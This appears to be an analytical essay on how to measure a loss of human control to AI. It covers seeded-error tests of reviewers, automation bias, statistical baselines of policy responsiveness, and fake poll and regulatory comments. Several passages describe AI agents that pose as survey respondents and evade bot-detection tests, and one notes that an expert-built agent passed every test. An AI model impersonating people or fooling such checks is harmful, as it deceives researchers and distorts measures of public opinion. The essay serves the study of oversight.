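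Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did. A seeded-error test can therefore make reviewers look better than they normally are. If an AI system makes one mistake in 1,000 cases and testers plant another in every 50, reviewers see about 21 times as many bad cases as usual. Airports use this effect by regularly adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, which both tests screeners and keeps them alert.

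People also often miss serious errors when they review other people's work. Sara Schroter and colleagues sent medical papers with nine major planted errors to 607 of a journal's reviewers (*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, 2008). In the first paper, the reviewers found fewer than three of the nine on average. If people checking an AI-written paper found three of nine such errors, that would be poor, but no worse than these reviewers did.

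Evidence suggests that people find it hard to overrule an AI system's advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggested ratings were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. Older software had a similar effect, though the figures aren't directly comparable. In a 2012 review, *Automation bias*, Kate Goddard and colleagues estimated that incorrect advice from medical decision-support systems raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent.

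A commenter on the forum post points out that testers tend to plant the kinds of mistake they expect. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for small nodules in lung scans, and added a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule. Twenty of them didn't notice it. A test that planted only nodules would not have revealed this. Some of AI's mistakes may likewise be so unlike human ones that testers don't think to plant them.

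The same commenter notes that organisations may fail to act on errors their reviewers find, because they are slow to respond or fear legal liability. Terry Carney, the tribunal member who ruled against a Robodebt claim, would have passed a seeded-error test, but his ruling didn't stop the scheme.

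## How would one build a baseline that could reveal a loss of control?

Anyone who wants to detect a loss of control has to decide which past period to compare the present with and work out the smallest loss the data could show. They also need a way to separate AI's effect from other changes, and an indicator that AI won't corrupt.

### Which past, and which humans?

The 1950s are a flawed reference period for the United States because officials in much of the South kept most black people from voting. In Mississippi, fewer than 7 percent of black residents of voting age had registered by 1964, compared with about 60 percent by 1967, after the Voting Rights Act. The decade's advantages are that pollsters were already at work and computers played almost no part in government.

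"Human control" over Mississippi's government in 1950 was therefore largely control by white people. The table shows how much a policy's chance of adoption rises when support for it rises by 10 points among white residents, black residents or both, in a hypothetical state that is 60 percent white and 40 percent black.

| Whose support rises by 10 points | Effect in 1950 | Effect in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
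| White residents only | 6 points | 3.6 points |
| Black residents only | 0 points | 2.4 points |
| Everyone | 6 points | 6 points |

White residents have lost 40 percent of their control, black residents have gained some, and residents as a whole have as much as before. The result depends on which residents are counted, so anyone building a baseline has to specify which humans it covers.

The reference period also has to include normal variation. Using the low point of Gilens's national series, in the mid-1960s, as the standard could hide a large loss, while using the high point, four decades later, would probably show a loss regardless of AI's effect. The most defensible standard is probably the last few decades before AI came into wide use, with older data to show how much the indicator varies without AI.

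That period ends at different times for different institutions. For national legislation it might end around 2022. For Dutch student grants it would have to end before 2002, because software was already deciding nearly every case by then.

Gaps in the record are also a problem. Gilens and Page's data stop in 2002. If someone compared those data with data from 2027 onwards, any change between 2003 and 2026 would look like an effect of AI.

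### How large a loss could the data show?

Suppose we estimate the slope of policy on opinion in a baseline period and again later. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall at the usual 5 percent significance level, the fall has to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference:

standard error of the difference = √(baseline standard error² + later standard error²)

The calculations below assume that policies are independent, so quadrupling the number of policies halves the standard error.

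The estimated slope for average citizens, leaving out the affluent and interest groups, was 0.64, with a standard error of 0.08. It rests on 1,779 policies over 22 years, or about 81 a year. For a study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving to 0.32 at the 5 percent significance level, the standard error of the difference could be no more than 0.114 (0.32 ÷ 2.8). The later period would then need about 1,700 policies, which would take 21 years to collect at the old rate. Another 22 years of data would raise the chance to 81 percent.

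| Years of new data | Smallest fall with an 80 percent chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 5 | 81% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 22 | 50% |
| Unlimited | 35% |

Researchers would also have to wait to learn whether the last proposals succeeded, though most of the changes Gilens and Page recorded happened within two years.

In the last row of the table, no amount of new data would reliably reveal a 25% fall, because the baseline is uncertain and nobody can go back and poll Americans in 1985.

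The estimate for low-income people is a much worse baseline. After Enns corrected for Simpson's paradox, it was 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.53, based on 723 policies. The standard error is about 0.105, and a halving would be a fall of 0.165. Even with unlimited new data, researchers would have just a 35 percent chance of detecting that fall. If they started afresh, they would need about 4,560 policies in each period, or nearly 140 years' worth at the old rate.

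Making this estimate more precise would not make it a useful baseline, because Enns's simulations suggest that it would hardly change even if the influence of the poor passed entirely to the affluent.

### What denser data would change

If pollsters asked about 320 proposals a year instead of 81, researchers could gather the 1,700 policies in a little over five years, provided the new questions concerned separate decisions.

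Researchers can also look for more old data. Enns mentions an expanded version of Gilens's dataset with 2,334 questions from 1964 to 2006. If precision improved in proportion, the time needed to detect a halving of responsiveness would fall from 21 years to 17. But some of the extra questions come from the 1960s, when responsiveness may have been unusually low, so including them could make the baseline a worse description of the recent past.

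Using the 50 states helps less than one might expect, because they often change together. In the simplest case, the number of independent observations they are worth is:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of states and r is the correlation between them. With 50 states and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number is 8.5.

Routine decisions by officials offer far more data than major decisions by legislatures. A parliament may settle a few dozen major questions a year, while a benefits agency decides that many cases in a morning. But these routine decisions show only whether people control how an agency applies the law, not whether they control what the law is.

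### Separating AI from everything else

A fall in public control may mean that power has passed to other people. If the American immigration courts had started using AI to draft rulings in 2025, while the administration was replacing many of their judges, someone who only compared rulings from before and after might have blamed the software for the change.

The usual remedy is to compare places that adopt a technology at different times, which economists call staggered adoption. In 2007, well before today's AI, Indiana began replacing local welfare caseworkers with online forms and call centres run by IBM. The new system reached about two-thirds of counties before the state abandoned it. Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer (2023) used the staggered introduction to estimate that, a year after automation, enrolment was 15 percent lower in food stamps and 24 percent lower in cash welfare than it would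 otherwise have been. Because the recession of 2008 was pushing enrolment up everywhere, a before-and-after comparison for the whole state would have mixed the two effects.

Wu and Meyer measured enrolment, but researchers could use the same design with an indicator of control. Suppose three agencies regularly run seeded-error tests, and staff at each initially catch 80 percent of the planted mistakes. After an agency adopts AI, its staff become less careful, and the catch rate falls by 5 percentage points a year.

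| | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A, adopts AI at the start of 2027 | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Agency B, adopts AI at the start of 2029 | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Agency C, never adopts AI | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Comparing B with C between 2028 and 2030 correctly shows that AI lowered B's catch rate by 10 points. But A's rate also fell by 10 points over the same period, so comparing B with A would wrongly show no harm from AI. The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that the standard regression for staggered adoption includes comparisons like the one between B and A. The mistake would matter a great deal here, because a gradual loss of control by definition keeps growing after adoption. Researchers should compare new adopters only with agencies that have not yet adopted AI.

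Agencies don't adopt AI at random. An agency with too many cases may buy it sooner, and its staff would probably have become less careful even without it. It helps somewhat to check that adopters and non-adopters had similar trends before adoption. A government would do better to draw lots for the order in which its offices receive the system, much as the tax experiment in Kananga chose neighbourhoods at random. If the government couldn't equip every office at once, some would have to wait anyway, so drawing lots would add little burden.

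Detection could be much faster. Suppose 20 agencies adopt AI and 20 similar ones don't, and each tests its staff with 100 planted mistakes before and after the adoption. If catch rates typically drift by about 10 percentage points for unrelated reasons, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 10 points. They might have their answer in a year or two.

Finding that AI caused a loss of control doesn't show who gained it. Imagine two agencies where the slope of decisions on public opinion falls from 0.6 to 0.3 after they adopt AI. In the first, the minister uses the software to impose her own view on every office, and the slope of decisions on her wishes rises from 0.2 to 0.5, so control has passed to her. In the second, that slope stays at 0.2. Control there may have passed to the software, to the company that supplies it, or to nobody, if decisions have become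 more erratic.

Ministers don't publish everything they want, but researchers can compare decisions before and after a minister leaves. If the decisions change with the minister, she probably had control over them. If they change when the supplier updates its model, while the law, the minister and the applicants stay the same, the software or the supplier probably had control. Some of those changes might correct old errors, so someone would still have to examine the cases.

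None of these comparisons can detect a change that happens everywhere at once. If voters, journalists and legislators everywhere consult the same few AI systems, places that adopt AI in their agencies and places that don't will change together, and comparing them won't reveal the effect. The year effects in Caughey and Warshaw's model have the same weakness. Kulveit and colleagues are worried mostly about changes across a whole society, so the designs best able to identify AI as a cause are poorly suited to testing much of their hypothesis. For society-wide changes, researchers have only long national series, which would reveal a change slowly, as calculated above.

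### Who is answering the survey?

Any estimate of how strongly policy responds to public opinion depends on polls, and pollsters now collect many of their answers online, where they can't see who is responding. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that takes surveys while posing as a person. The agent has an invented age, income and home state, remembers its earlier answers, and makes plausible typos. It made only 10 errors in 6,000 attempts at the questions researchers use to catch bots and inattentive people. It also nearly always declined tasks that are easy for AI but hard for people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly.

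The agent normally named China as America's main military rival in 86 percent of trials, but adding one sentence telling it never to be negative about China reduced that to 12 percent. Westwood also examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead.

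That result depends heavily on how close the race was. If 1,600 people split evenly, 17 fake supporters put one candidate ahead but raise that candidate's share only from 50 to 50.5 percent. An error of half a point would do little harm to a long series on responsiveness, but a large share of fake answers could distort the baseline, particularly if that share grew over time.

Estimates of that share vary. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing a survey is much easier than surviving undetected on a platform that checks identities and tracks accounts over time. They also point out that Westwood withheld his code, so others can't test his main claims. One coauthor works for Prolific, a survey platform, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. The objection is still sound, because Westwood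 showed what an agent could do without measuring how many are doing it.

The best evidence on how common AI responses are in online surveys comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave a survey containing 12 tests for AI to 211 people in person and to nearly 900 respondents on seven online platforms, then used the five tests that best separated people from AI. Only 2.4 percent of in-person respondents failed at least one. Online, the failure rate ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent among respondents recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted in text.

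Contamination also changed the survey's results. When respondents rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, the Mechanical Turk group averaged 2.33 and the people interviewed in person averaged 0.86. Once Zhang and colleagues removed the suspected AI responses, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that none of them detected. Running it cost $6.23 per survey and participants earned $1, so nobody would use it to make money. But someone who wanted to change a poll's result could run the 52 fake respondents in Westwood's calculation for about $320, provided the agents could get into the poll.

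Real people also use AI to help them answer. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45 percent of participants copied or pasted text, or tried to, on a page with an open-ended question. Zhang and colleagues' tests may miss this kind of help. AI is also not the only source of bad data. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of online surveys, mentions coordinated fraud by humans as part of the same problem.

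Fake poll answers can make a government look more responsive than it is. Suppose real support is 40 percent for one policy and 60 percent for another, and the more popular one is 8 percentage points more likely to become law. The true slope is 0.4 (8 ÷ 20). Now suppose a fifth of respondents are AI agents that split evenly on every question. Measured support becomes 42 and 58 percent, and the slope appears to be 0.5 (8 ÷ 16). If the slope had been 0.5 before the agents arrived, a researcher would conclude that nothing had changed, although the public had lost a fifth of its control. If the agents instead all gave the same answer to each question, but that answer varied between questions, the slope could look too flat.

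Westwood thinks samples drawn from lists of home addresses are probably immune. They also cost more, so a pollster with a fixed budget could survey fewer people or ask fewer questions, and any real change would take longer to detect. A reasonable compromise would be to run a smaller survey of verified people alongside the online one for several years. If support for a set of policies was 4 points higher in the online polls than in the verified survey, and the gap then grew to 9 points, researchers would know that the online polls were changing as a measure of opinion.

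### Fake letters to regulators

Comments on proposed regulations let people object before an agency acts, but the number of comments can be a poor measure of public attention because many may be fake. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021).

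About 8.5 million of the comments came from a secret campaign by the largest broadband companies, which wanted the repeal, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. One college student who opposed the repeal submitted another 7.7 million using only ordinary software, years before ChatGPT.

A researcher who counted comments would have recorded the largest burst of public participation in the agency's history. Correcting that impression took a long investigation by the New York Office of the Attorney General, whose report, *Fake Comments*, appeared in 2021, more than three years after the repeal. Its summary lists internal emails, invoices and bank records among the evidence.

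AI makes it easier to write comments that don't look alike. Government Technology carried a report that more than 20,000 comments opposing a plan to phase out gas appliances in southern California came through CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. The regional air-quality board dropped the plan. A few of the people named as senders said they had not sent the comments, but the company denies sending any without consent or using AI to fabricate them. If most of the senders did agree, the comments were closer to an organised petition than to fraud, and counting them would not show which they were.

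### When an indicator becomes a target

An indicator that works while nobody depends on it may fail once people have a reason to improve their score on it. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control.

Suppose regulators decide that human reviewers should overrule at least 5 percent of an AI system's decisions. An office handles 1,000 cases, and the AI gets 50 of them wrong. Conscientious reviewers would meet the target by finding and reversing those 50. Busy reviewers could report the same 5 percent by reversing 50 cases at random, which would correct two or three mistakes and create about 47 new ones.

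Targets can do some good even when they distort the figures. In the 2000s, English hospitals had to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye found that hospitals admitted extra patients to meet the deadline, but also that waits became shorter and fewer patients died. The target seems to have helped patients, but it made waiting times a worse guide to how well doctors were deciding whom to admit.

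Making a measure unpredictable gives some protection against gaming. In Zhang and colleagues' study, every agent that experts built without knowledge of the survey failed the tests, while the one built with full knowledge passed. Researchers could likewise vary the mistakes they plant, choose the policies they study at random, and keep some indicators out of any law or bonus scheme. However, people have less reason to trust a measure whose details are secret. Publishing the details afterwards would help, as long as the next round used different ones.

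### How the indicators compare

The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence for each family of indicators. "Direction" means how clearly a change in the indicator shows whether people have gained or lost control. "Contamination" means how easily AI could change the reading without changing control.

| Indicators | Length of series | Direction | Noise | Speed of warning | Contamination |
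|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match between policy and majority opinion | Long: American polls since the 1930s | Poor: it can rise by accident | High: depends on which issues pollsters choose | Slow: old laws persist | High: relies on polls |
| Slope of policy on opinion | Long: US states since 1936 | Fair: polarisation can also steepen it | High: a halving could take two decades to detect | Slow: policy takes years to follow opinion | High: fake answers can raise or lower it |
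| Public reaction to spending | Medium: mostly since the 1970s | Fair: a weak reaction may mean contentment | High: one observation a year in each country | Medium: opinion can react within a year | High: relies on polls |
| Officials' discretion and reversals on appeal | Medium: US laws since 1947, patchy appeal records | Poor: discretion can serve or escape control | Medium: depends on coding and on who appeals | Medium: appeals can take years | Medium: AI makes appeals cheaper to write |
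| Labour share, markups and share ownership | Long: US labour share since 1947 | Poor: income and ownership are not influence | Medium: methods and revisions change the trend | Slow: pay can fall after bargaining power has gone | Low: relies on business and tax records |
| Government's need for taxpayers and soldiers | Long: budgets and army sizes go back centuries | Fair: less need permits neglect but doesn't ensure it | Low for budgets, higher for military force | Fast: need should fall before policy changes | Low: relies on budgets and head counts |
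| Expert ratings of democracy | Very long: some since 1789 | Fair: they miss who drafts and advises | Medium: experts may share a bias | Medium: yearly, but a slow drift is hard to trust | Medium: experts may consult the same AI |
| Voting power and decisive coalitions | Long for written rules, none for AI members | Fair: depends on who votes together | Low where the rule is known, very high elsewhere | Fast for formal changes, none for informal advice | Low: relies on rules and membership lists |
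| Seeded-error tests | Short and scattered: airport tests since 1978 | Good, if testers also count wrongly rejected cases | Low: testers can run hundreds | Fast: results within weeks | Medium: reviewers may use AI to spot planted errors |
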